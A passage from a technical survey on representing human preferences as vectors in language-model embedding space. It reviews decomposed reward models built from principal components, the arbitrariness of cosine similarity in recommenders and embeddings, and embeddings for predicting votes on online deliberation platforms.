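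*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) has a language model read preference pairs and propose principles that would explain the choices, instead of starting from a fixed list. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, using the ten strongest features from each method for each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But when both sets went into one regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, eight principles were significant compared with four features, so each method adds information that the other lacks.

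Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a long list of features rather than a short one. They pass each text through Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and apply a sparse autoencoder that someone else had already trained on the model's activations. They record the highest strength each feature reaches in the text, which gives an embedding in which about 61,500 coordinates have descriptions. To compare two collections of texts, they subtract how often each feature occurs in one from how often it occurs in the other. They used this method to compare chatbots and found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguities in a question more often than nine other models.

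If the two collections were winning and losing responses, this subtraction would give the mean difference μ from section 2, one named feature at a time. Like μ, it would not correct for length or other correlated features. The ready-made list saves the work of training an autoencoder for every dataset and can include much rarer features than 32 directions can. But Goodfire, the company that trained this autoencoder, removed many features related to harmful content, which an analyst would need to find what LMArena's users were rewarding.

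## Splitting one preference vector into many with principal components

A single preference vector averages over everyone whose choices went into it, so it can be a poor fit for people with unusual tastes. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to get many vectors from the same choices. They subtract the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, find the principal components of the differences, and treat each component as a separate preference. A few choices by a new user then determine how to mix the components. The resulting Decomposed Reward Models do well on the paper's benchmarks, but the components mostly describe how responses differ, and the new user's choices are needed to show which differences that user prefers.

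### From 550,000 pairs to 100 heads

The data are 550,000 pairs from several sources, including human choices from HH-RLHF and GPT models' choices from UltraFeedback. The embeddings are the internal states of one of three frozen language models. Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM are reward models, while gemma-2-9b-it is an ordinary instruction-following model.

A head is a vector that turns an embedding into a score. Gemma-2B-RM's embeddings have 2,048 coordinates, so the differences have 2,048 principal components. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so each component v gives two heads, v and −v. The main experiments use the 50 components with the most variance, which makes 100 heads.

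Luo and colleagues mix the heads using a method adapted from *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024). Each head predicts the new user's labelled choices and gets a weight proportional to exp(−L), where L is its loss on them. Lee and colleagues use the number of wrong predictions as L, because log-loss has no upper limit and a single odd example can nearly eliminate a head. With five labelled examples from one set of safety questions, counting errors gave 69% accuracy, compared with 63% for log-loss. Luo and colleagues nevertheless use log-loss, averaged over the user's pairs.

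With mirrored heads, this rule has a simple interpretation. Let m be the mean difference over the new user's pairs, after the rescaling that the method applies. Because log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, the weight on v divided by the weight on −v is exactly exp(v·m). If the score gaps are small, the net weight on v is roughly proportional to v·m, and the mixture points along

Σ (v_i·m) v_i.

This sum is the part of m that lies within the span of the 50 components. With all 2,048 components, the sum would be m itself, as it would with any other complete set of perpendicular directions. Using principal components therefore matters mainly because it determines which 50 directions are kept. Keeping few directions can help because a mean of five differences in 2,048 dimensions is very noisy.

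### How much comes from the components?

The personalised benchmark is RPR ("reasonable preference reversal"), from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo wrote two responses to each prompt and two criteria that favour different responses. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional and historical facts, and the other is discussion of the effect on the food industry. Models that don't see the criterion score about 50%.

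Luo and colleagues use five categories of criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour. They treat each category as a new user and use five of its pairs as that user's labelled choices. On RewardBench, a more general benchmark for reward models, they use 15 pairs per category. The table lists the overall accuracies.

| Benchmark and embedding model | Single head | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | Decomposed heads |
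|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma-2B-RM | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| RPR, Llama3-8B-RM | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| RPR, gemma-2-9b-it | 0.746 | 0.630 | – | 0.796 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-RM | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| RewardBench, Llama3-8B-RM | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| RewardBench, gemma-2-9b-it | 0.759 | 0.770 | – | 0.830 |

The single head is one preference vector trained on the 550,000 pairs. It uses none of the new user's choices, so comparing it with the decomposed heads mixes the benefit of the components with the benefit of five relevant labels. The random heads are a fairer comparison because they are weighted with the same labels. On RPR with Gemma-2B-RM, 100 uniform random heads score 0.134 higher than the single head, and switching to principal components adds another 0.052. Most of the improvement comes from having many heads and some labels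 to weight them by.

With gemma-2-9b-it, however, random heads do much worse than the single head on RPR, and the components beat them by 0.166. So the components do contribute something, and how much depends heavily on the embedding model. (Luo and colleagues write that the decomposed heads improve on the single head by 7.8% and 26% with this model. Those are the gains over random heads. The gains over the single head are 9.4% on RewardBench and 6.7% on RPR.)

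The random baseline is unstable. Uniform and Gaussian heads score 0.848 and 0.771 on RPR, although they should be almost the same kind of random direction in 2,048 dimensions if both recipes draw numbers centred on zero. The result may depend on which heads happened to be drawn, and the reported standard deviations cover only the choice of labelled pairs. Luo and colleagues also mention mirrored copies only for the decomposed heads. If the random heads had no copies, 100 of them with nearly equal weights would add up to an arbitrary direction unrelated to the user, which would put them at a disadvantage and make the components look better than they are.

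Another baseline follows Lee and colleagues' design and uses trained heads instead of random ones. It scored 0.721 on RPR with Gemma-2B-RM, and its accuracy didn't vary with the choice of labelled pairs. Its heads had probably become nearly identical, in which case weighting them differently changes nothing. The most useful missing baseline would score responses along m, the mean difference of the user's five pairs, without any heads. Comparing the method with this baseline would show how much the restriction to 50 components improves accuracy.

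### Checking the link to preference learning

Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for using principal components. They start from the penalised objective in section 2,

E[log σ(w·z)] − λ|w|²,

whose slope is E[(1 − σ(w·z))z] − 2λw. For small t they replace 1 − σ(t) with 1/2 + ct, where c is a constant they leave unspecified. They also assume that the differences z have been centred, so their mean μ is zero and the 1/2 contributes nothing. Setting the slope to zero then gives

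Σw = (2λ/c)w.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ. The equation therefore seems to imply that a fitted preference vector is a principal component.

But c is −1/4, so the equation is Σw = −8λw. Take the dot product of both sides with w. The left side becomes the average of (w·z)², which can't be negative, and the right side becomes −8λ|w|², which is negative unless w is zero. The only solution is therefore w = 0, a model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning.

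A better approximation wouldn't help. Because log σ(t) bends downwards everywhere, spreading out score gaps that average zero can only lower the average of log σ(t), so the best w is exactly zero. This is expected because centring removes μ, which carries the preference. If we keep μ, we get the solution from section 2, which is a principal component only in special cases, such as when μ lies along one.

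The paper also has a version that requires w to have length one, which rules out zero. Principal components are solutions to that version, but in the wrong order. When the differences are centred and the gaps are small, the objective is approximately −log 2 − (w·Σw)/8, which is highest in the direction of lowest variance. The last principal component would therefore be the best head and the first would be the worst.

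Luo and colleagues say that the link is approximate and that the two methods aren't equivalent. The error in the derivation is more basic, but it doesn't affect their experiments because the algorithm never uses the derivation. Experiments have to show whether 50 principal components make a good set of directions to mix, and the table gives that evidence.

### What the largest component measures

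Without centring, the principal components would be the same whatever people chose, because Σ doesn't depend on which text won. The software that Luo and colleagues use centres the data, which subtracts μμᵀ (the matrix of products of μ's coordinates) from Σ. The choices affect the components only through this subtraction, which lowers the variance along the mean difference. Two populations with exactly opposite tastes would produce identical components, because μμᵀ is the same for μ and −μ.

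The component with the most variance can align poorly with the preference, as in the politeness and length example in section 2. The larger component is "politer and longer", and the smaller is "politer but shorter". When winners were more polite but no longer than losers, the fitted vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the smaller component and 0.11 with the larger one.

In practice, though, the largest component by itself scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the trained head, with 0.735 against 0.733 for Gemma-2B-RM and 0.869 against 0.862 for Llama3-8B-RM. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) repeats the natural interpretation that this component "aligns with the majority preference".

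The embedding models probably explain this. Both are reward models, and training a reward model changes its embeddings so that one direction separates winners from losers. Winner and loser end up far apart along that direction when the choice is clear and near together when it is less clear, so the differences vary widely along it even after centring. Gemma-2B-RM may even have learned from the same choices. Ray2333, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has released two Gemma-2B reward models, including *GRM-Gemma-2B-sftreg*, and trained both on the mixture that Luo and colleagues decompose. If Gemma-2B-RM is one of them, as seems likely, its largest component partly recovers a preference that the model had already learned from the labels.

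The gemma-2-9b-it model would be a better test because it isn't a reward model, but Luo and colleagues give no results for its individual heads. Even if its largest component tracked quality, someone would still need labelled pairs to know which end meant higher quality.

### Is there a humour component?

Luo and colleagues write that one component may correlate strongly with safety while another reflects humour. To find such components, they tested the top 100 heads on each category and reported the best. With Gemma-2B-RM, head 9 had 96.4% accuracy on the humour pairs and head 12 had 82.5% on the storytelling pairs.

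Even if all 100 heads performed at chance, the best one would probably score well above 50%. Judging by the reported fractions, the five RPR categories each contain between 80 and 104 pairs. On 84 pairs, a head performing at chance has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The best of 100 such heads is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 64%. Across the five categories, this figure ranges from 62% to 64%. The winning heads all scored about 80% or more, so chance alone doesn't explain their accuracy.

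Choosing the best heads can still inflate their scores. If a dozen heads each had a true accuracy of 75%, the best would score about 83% on 84 pairs, close to head 12's score on storytelling.

Guessing is also too low a baseline. The 64% figure assumes that a head's successes on different pairs are independent. But if the funny responses all differ from the other responses in their pairs in a similar way, any direction that aligns with that difference will get most of the pairs right, so some random directions could score far above 64%. The uniform random heads, once weighted, reached 90.7% on humour. A fairer test would compare the best principal component with the best of 100 random directions.

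The names have other problems. Head 9 was also the joint best on user-friendliness, and head 12 was the best on linguistic creativity, so neither is specific to one trait. Picking the best head for each of the five categories with hindsight would give an overall accuracy of 87.1%, still below the mixture's 90.0%, so what distinguishes a category is spread over several components. Principal components must also be perpendicular, and there is no reason for humour and storytelling to be. In Movva and colleagues' test of automatic naming, descriptions of principal components held up on new pairs far less often than descriptions of sparse features.

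Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the heads by hand. To justify a head's name, one could choose the head using half of a category's pairs, test it on the other half, and check that it does worse on unrelated categories. The name might still be accurate for only one kind of data. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post on LessWrong, tested a reward model with 19 labelled heads. On two structured benchmarks, 17 or 18 of the heads predicted human judgements better than chance, but only one did on HH-RLHF.

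Comparing a component with a ready-made "humour direction" is also an unreliable way to name it. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had two language models write contrasting texts for the same six concepts, then took the mean difference for each concept from each model's texts. The two models' directions for "formatting" had a cosine similarity of 0.93, but their directions for "repetition" had a cosine similarity of −0.25, although both sets of texts looked correct.

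### Starting from the names

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, instead name the dimensions before looking for directions. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in a sample of pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. It judges which option in a pair has more of each quality. A Bradley-Terry fit turns those judgements into scores, and a regression finds the direction in embedding space that best predicts the scores.

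Principal components capture at least as much variance as any other set of the same number of directions, so they are a natural benchmark. The named directions captured 47–58% as much variance as the same number of principal components for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 14% as much for chatbot responses. The language model may have missed some important reasons, but the result is also consistent with chatbot responses varying mostly in ways nobody would give as a reason for choosing one.

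In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the preference model predicted new choices better when restricted to the named directions than when restricted to random ones. Participants could also read and correct what the model had inferred about them, which they could not do with unnamed components, and these corrections can improve the predictions further.

### New users who are real people

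A category such as humour is a more consistent "user" than a person is, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote one response in every pair to satisfy it. To model people, *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of shared directions from many users' labelled choices, then fits a few weights for each new user. Unlike principal components, these directions depend on what people chose.

They can also pick up anything else that separates chosen from rejected responses. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. Centred principal components are less exposed to such an error because subtracting the mean removes any shift common to every pair, though it also removes any preference that everyone shares.

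Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's preference vector into a part shared by everyone and an individual part. They fitted this model to 200 annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared part predicted choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the reward model they started from. Removing the individual parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the noise. For 60 new users, fitting an individual part to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting it to 50 pairs gave no improvement over the shared vector. Individual parts gave no reliable benefit for PRISM's annotators either.

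The method can find individual preferences when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They tested only one embedding model, though, and the method could still have missed weaker differences. Movva and colleagues got a small gain from giving each person a weight for prose versus lists, but they used 16 conversations per person to learn that one weight. Five choices may be enough to distinguish a request for jokes from a request for scientific rigour but far too few to learn how one annotator differs from the rest.

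## Recommender systems: when the angle between two vectors is arbitrary

A natural way to compare two groups of people who each have a preference vector is to measure the angle between the vectors. A cosine similarity near 1 would suggest that the groups want the same things, and one near zero that their tastes are unrelated. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) compares individual annotators in this way. It trains a reward model that learns a vector of eight numbers for each of 21 annotators, then groups the annotators by the cosine similarities between their vectors.

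The difficulty is that two models can make identical predictions and still give different angles. The clearest demonstration comes from recommender systems.

### Same recommendations, different angles

A recommender system predicts which items, such as films, a user will choose. One common method, matrix factorisation, starts from a table of who watched what. It learns a short vector for every user and every film, so that the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector approximates their entry in the table. Engineers often then use the cosine similarity between two films' vectors to measure how alike the films are. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this similarity can be arbitrary.

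Take two hidden dimensions, two films and one user. If we triple every film's first number and divide every user's first number by three, all the dot products stay the same:

| First dimension of the films | Film A | Film B | User | Predicted scores | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Tripled | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0.67, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
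| Divided by three | (0.33, 1) | (0.33, −1) | (6, 1) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The films are unrelated, similar or opposite depending on the row, and the viewing data can't tell us which row is right.

Whether training determines the scaling depends on the penalty. Steck and colleagues compare two common ones. One applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, which the rescaling leaves unchanged, so all three rows do equally well. The other penalises the user vectors and the film vectors separately. If the squared user numbers on some dimension add up to P and the squared film numbers to Q, stretching the films by a factor c makes this penalty P/c² + c²Q, which is lowest at the one value of c that makes the two terms equal. The solution is then unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines.

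The product penalty leaves the scaling of the hidden dimensions free, which can lead to absurd results. With as many hidden dimensions as films, one permissible scaling makes all the film vectors perpendicular, so every film is similar only to itself. Another gives quite different similarities, yet both produce the same recommendations.

Penalising the two vectors separately makes their cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising the product predicted held-out data better. They also leave open whether the unique cosines match what people mean by similarity.

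Since they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity, they tested the point on simulated data with a known answer. They assigned 1,000 items to five clusters and had 20,000 simulated users choose items according to their cluster preferences and each item's popularity. They then learned 50-dimensional vectors. Three moderate rescalings of the product-penalty solution gave very different maps of item similarity, and the separate penalties gave a fourth map. The comparison is visual, so it shows that the cosines vary a lot but not how often they would mislead someone.

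Word embeddings have the same problem. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that popular training methods determine the embeddings only up to an invertible matrix, which is a reversible linear change of coordinates. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve all cosines. For embeddings with 300 coordinates, that leaves 45,149 free parameters that affect the cosines but not the fit. When the researchers rescaled the coordinates of one set of embeddings to suit a word-similarity test, its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.70 to 0.80. They tuned the scaling on the test itself, so the gain shows how much the choice of coordinates can change the score, not that the embedding is better.

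### The same freedom in preference vectors

A preference vector is in a better position than a film vector, because the text embeddings are frozen before the fit begins. But another embedding model could hold the same information in different coordinates. Suppose an invertible matrix A turns every embedding e into Ae. Each embedding difference z becomes Az, and if the weights become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w), then

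(A⁻ᵀw)·(Az) = w·z.

Every score gap and predicted probability is the same as before, so without a penalty, the refitted model makes the same predictions. With a ridge penalty, the fit can change because the penalty depends on the length of w. Section 1 covered this for rotations, which preserve angles, but stretching or skewing the space does not preserve them.

Return to politeness and length, and suppose that one group cares only about politeness and another only about length. Here are three ways of describing the same texts:

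| Coordinates | Politeness group | Length group | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness; length | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Politeness; politeness + length | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | −0.71 |
| Politeness; (length − 0.8 × politeness)/0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |

Everyone's preferences are unchanged in the middle row. The length group has a weight of −1 on politeness only because we have to subtract politeness from the sum to get length back.

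In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) transformed a hidden layer in trained image classifiers and undid the change in the next layer's weights, so the predictions stayed the same. When the transformation stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, about 37% of images got a different nearest neighbour by cosine similarity.

One of the checks in section 1 takes the dot product of the weights w with the difference between the embeddings of a formal and an informal version of a message. This dot product is the same in all coordinates, because w and the difference transform in opposite ways. Dividing it by their lengths gives a cosine, which can change with the coordinates.

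Models that learn several shared directions and a list of weights for each person have exactly the same problem as recommender systems. Eldagla and colleagues note that mixing the shared directions with any invertible matrix and applying the inverse to everyone's weights doesn't change the fit. They therefore report only the directions they get by combining the shared directions with the weights, one for the whole population and one for each person, which the mixing doesn't affect. The eight numbers per worker could be just as arbitrary, depending on how the reward model uses them.

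### Comparing scores instead of angles

Steck and colleagues suggest taking cosines between the model's predictions instead of between the hidden vectors. The equivalent for preference vectors is to take a shared set of text differences, score each one with both vectors, and correlate the two lists of scores. If the order of the texts within each pair is random, the average difference is about zero and the correlation is

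w·Σv / √((w·Σw)(v·Σv)),

where w and v are the two preference vectors and Σ is the second-moment matrix from section 2. A change of coordinates turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, which exactly offsets the change in the weights.

With Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 and a score correlation of 0.8. The correlation is 0.8 in all three rows of the last table, and it equals the cosine in the bottom row because the coordinates there are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the differences are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means the two groups' vectors favour the same text in about 80% of pairs.

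Score correlation works even when the vectors come from different embedding models, whose coordinates may differ in number and meaning. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares classifier directions from two language models by correlating their scores on the same samples. It takes the absolute value of the correlation, which would be a mistake for preferences because two groups with exactly opposite tastes would look identical.

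The best evidence for the measure comes from probes that classify texts. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained probes on 24 datasets and tested whether a probe's similarity to one trained on a different dataset predicted its AUC on that dataset. Similarity computed with the formula above, using that other dataset's covariance as Σ, explained at least 93% of the variation in AUC in every condition, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% to 72%.

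Some of this success is built in, because the paper's proof shows that the similarity and the AUC both depend on how well the probe separates the new dataset's classes. The relation also weakened, to 79%, when the reference was a mean difference instead of a fitted probe. Still, a measure of agreement should depend on how well the classes are separated, and ordinary cosine does not. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which first reported the pattern, gives a likely reason. Its data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192, so thousands of directions along which texts hardly differ added noise to the cosine.

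Angles can also exaggerate a change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four language models and applied them unchanged to models developed from those four. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probes' weights, so it couldn't affect their scores.

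Score correlation is also limited because it depends on the texts. If politeness and length were unrelated in the collection, the two groups' scores would have a correlation of 0 instead of 0.8. The groups would also disagree on any pair where one reply is politer but shorter. From the 0.8, we can conclude that they would mostly choose the same texts from this collection, but not that they value the same things. I would therefore compute the correlation on more than one collection, including one in which the features of interest conflict.

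It also needs a baseline, because two fits to the same group's choices won't agree perfectly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. For the typical probe, the two least similar weight vectors had a cosine of only 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the language model, although they shared most of their training data. For mean differences, the figure was 0.99. Anyone comparing two groups should first split one group's choices in half, fit each half, and see how similar the two vectors are.

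### Do unit-length embeddings solve the problem?

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the fault Steck and colleagues found is in the training, not in cosine similarity. Many embedding models scale every vector to length one during training. Tripling one dimension would change the lengths, so the optimiser can't do it. Bouhsine accepts the criticism for recommenders trained on plain dot products, and adds that scaling their vectors to length one after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the vectors' directions.

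The argument is mostly right about embeddings, though the proof has a gap. Scaled to unit length, the two films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length one but now have a cosine of 0.5. The user vectors can offset the change as before. The lengths stay at one because the two films have the same squared coordinates. In a large collection of vectors pointing in many directions, no such rescaling would keep every length at one, so the claim should hold in practice.

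The reply gives us good reason to trust the cosine between two texts, but it helps much less with preference vectors, because a preference vector w isn't a text and nothing in the embedding model's training constrains it. Unit-length embeddings can also differ a lot along one direction and hardly at all along another, while the cosine between two preference vectors weights both directions equally.

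Suppose typical differences have size 1 on one coordinate and 0.1 on another, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The scores from the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) then have a correlation of 0.92, even though the cosine between the vectors is −0.6. If the differences are normally distributed, both vectors give the same text the higher score in about 87% of pairs. Such vectors can easily arise by accident. In an unpenalised fit, the weight on the coordinate with small differences has a standard error about ten times that of the other weight, so fits to two samples from the same population could give it opposite signs.

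### When a few dimensions dominate

Even between texts, a cosine can depend mostly on a few of the embedding's coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates. In the later layers, between one and five coordinates dominated the cosine between random words. After they removed a single coordinate from the last layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones.

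The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero barely changed the models' predictions. Shifting and rescaling every coordinate, as Freire and colleagues did, brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers.

The effect on a comparison of preference vectors depends on how the vectors were obtained. A mean difference is in the same units as the embeddings, so coordinates with large values dominate its cosine too. When Tsatsos compared mean differences between two models without rescaling, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out. For fitted weights, the effect tends to be the opposite. A coordinate with very large values needs only a small weight to change the score, so it may contribute almost nothing to the cosine even when it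 determines most of the choices.

Newer embedding models mostly have no dominant coordinates. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 models on seven datasets of sentence pairs. In ten, including most of those trained for comparing texts, no coordinate accounted for more than about 0.5% of the variance, and no alternative measure beat cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, mostly language models without that training, comparing the rank order of the coordinates worked better than cosine. The top coordinate accounted for 15% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 41% in GPT-2.

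Scaling the vectors to length one barely changed these results. E5-Mistral was trained for cosine comparison but was among the nine, so that kind of training doesn't guarantee evenly spread embeddings. An even spread also doesn't make cosines comparable across models. E5-large and all-mpnet-base are both among the ten, yet the average cosine between two random sentences is 0.70 in E5-large and 0.02 in all-mpnet-base.

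Parupudi tested only openly available models, so the results may not hold for commercial ones such as text-embedding-3-small, which Movva and colleagues used. The older warning still applies to vectors fitted to a language model's activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds coordinates with extreme values in the last layer of many modern language models and attributes them to a tendency to predict frequent words.

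## Opinions in online deliberation: similar wording against shared views

Two texts can have very similar embeddings even though hardly anyone would agree with both. This is a problem for online deliberation, where people write opinions in their own words and vote on other people's. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tests whether people vote for the statements most similar to what they wrote themselves. With ordinary embeddings, similarity predicts votes only moderately well, and it often fails when texts are worded alike but express different opinions, or the reverse. The paper proposes two remedies, one of which gives each participant their own preference vector.

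### Predicting votes from a participant's own words

Polis and Remesh are platforms for large public discussions. Participants write short statements and vote on statements by others, but no one has time to vote on all of them. Organisers therefore want to estimate the missing votes and to find groups of people with similar views. A simple way to do both is to embed every text and assume that people agree most with the statements whose embeddings are closest to those of their own.

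Blair and colleagues tried this on 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Five are Polis conversations on subjects such as Brexit and Seattle's minimum wage, and three are Remesh discussions on subjects such as campus protests. The other three are surveys in which participants gave their views on abortion or personalised chatbots and rated AI-written statements. From the votes and ratings, the researchers built 1.46 million triplets. Each contains an anchor a that a participant wrote, a statement p that they rated higher, and a statement n that they rated lower. A method gets the triplet right if it scores p above n.

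The 1.46 million triplets provide less independent evidence than it might seem. About 93% of them come from one Polis conversation, in Bowling Green, and the other four Polis datasets have only 11 to 19 participants each. The accuracies below are averages over datasets, so Bowling Green doesn't dominate them, but a conversation among 11 people counts as much as one among 298.

The embeddings have length one, so cosine similarity is just the dot product, and the margin by which p beats n is

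e(a)·e(p) − e(a)·e(n) = e(a)·(e(p) − e(n)).

This is the score gap from section 1 with e(a) in place of w. So ranking statements by cosine similarity uses each participant's own text as their preference vector, without fitting anything.

### Stance and nuisance

Blair and colleagues assume that, for each topic, a small set of directions carries people's stance and values. They call this the preference subspace, and they call everything at right angles to it nuisance, which includes style and wording. If e_S and e_N are the two parts of an embedding, the margin is a sum of two terms:

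margin = e_S(a)·(e_S(p) − e_S(n)) + e_N(a)·(e_N(p) − e_N(n)).

If p and n share a topic, subtraction largely removes it from the second term but leaves differences in wording. Cosine similarity weights both terms equally, although only the first reflects what the participant wants.

In the paper's example, the anchor states that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. One rewrite changes only "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". Another keeps the opinion but rewords it as a call for secular legislation. With the embedding model sentence-T5-XL, the anchor has a similarity of 0.87 to the rewrite that contradicts it and 0.82 to the one that agrees with it. The margin is −0.05, so if the stance term is positive, as it should be, the nuisance term more than cancels it.

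*ArguAgent* (2026), which describes a system that groups students for classroom debates, reports the same problem with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The embedding model rated "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" as highly similar, so the system uses a language model to identify students' positions instead.

Similarity does predict real votes to some extent. In the Polis and Remesh data, participants' approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to their own than for the least similar fifth. This could be because the embeddings represent stance, or because people who share a stance tend to use the same words.

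### Hard triplets

To separate the two explanations, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 875 participants' texts in two ways, one taking the opposite stance in mostly the original wording and the other keeping the stance but avoiding that wording. Each text and its two rewrites form a hard triplet, which a method gets right if it scores the same-stance rewrite higher than the opposite-stance one. The table gives accuracy with the original embedding models and after the retraining described below.

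| Embedding model | Real votes | Real votes, retrained | Hard triplets | Hard triplets, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

BGE-large's accuracy of 6.3% is far worse than guessing, so when wording and stance conflict, its similarities almost always follow the wording. Blair and colleagues conclude that the signal in real votes comes almost entirely from nuisance features that happen to correlate with preference.

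That conclusion is too strong, because hard triplets show that wording can outweigh stance, but not how much each contributes when people vote. Suppose the stance term is 0.05 in every triplet, and the nuisance term is −0.10 in hard triplets but equally likely to be anywhere between −0.10 and 0.10 in real ones. Cosine similarity then gets every hard triplet wrong and 75% of the real ones right, and all of its accuracy above chance on the real ones comes from stance.

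A robustness check in the paper gives better evidence that wording helps predict votes. The researchers retrained sentence-T5-XL on hard triplets after swapping the right and wrong answers in 90% of them, which rewards the model for following wording instead of stance. Its accuracy fell to 17.3% on hard triplets but was still 61.2% on real votes.

The hard triplets also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. No participant voted on the rewrites, so the test assumes that people would agree with a paraphrase of their opinion and reject its reversal. This is usually safe to assume, but a paraphrase can add a claim that the original author wouldn't accept.

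### Retraining the embedding model

The first remedy is to train the embedding model on triplets in which wording is misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions, from strongly supportive to strongly opposed, on each of 2,000 political and social issues. GPT-4o then rewrote a sample of them as hard triplets. For sentence-T5-XL, 750 of these triplets were enough. Training used a Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between the two cosine similarities. None of the training texts came from the 11 datasets.

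A theorem explains why this should help. It puts a weight k on the nuisance term in the margin, so that k = 1 gives cosine similarity and k = 0 ignores nuisance. It assumes that, when the stance parts of the three texts are held fixed, the nuisance term averaged over their nuisance parts never favours the preferred text and sometimes favours the other one. Under that condition, every k with 0 ≤ k < 1 gives a lower expected Bradley-Terry loss than k = 1.

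The proof looks at how the loss changes with k. At k = 0, its slope is the average of

−(1 − q) × (nuisance term),

where q is the probability that stance alone gives to the correct choice. The factor 1 − q is positive and depends only on stance, and the nuisance term is zero or negative on average for any given stance, so the slope is positive. The loss curves upwards in k, so it keeps rising all the way from 0 to 1.

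Because the slope is positive at k = 0, a slightly negative k would reduce the loss further. A model trained long enough on hard triplets would therefore learn to favour unfamiliar wording, which is no better than favouring familiar wording. Blair and colleagues stop training early to avoid this.

The theorem assumes that embeddings split cleanly into fixed stance and nuisance parts, but retraining changes the whole embedding. The theorem also does not cover real votes, where wording may help prediction and the best k may well be positive. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the method improves predictions of real votes.

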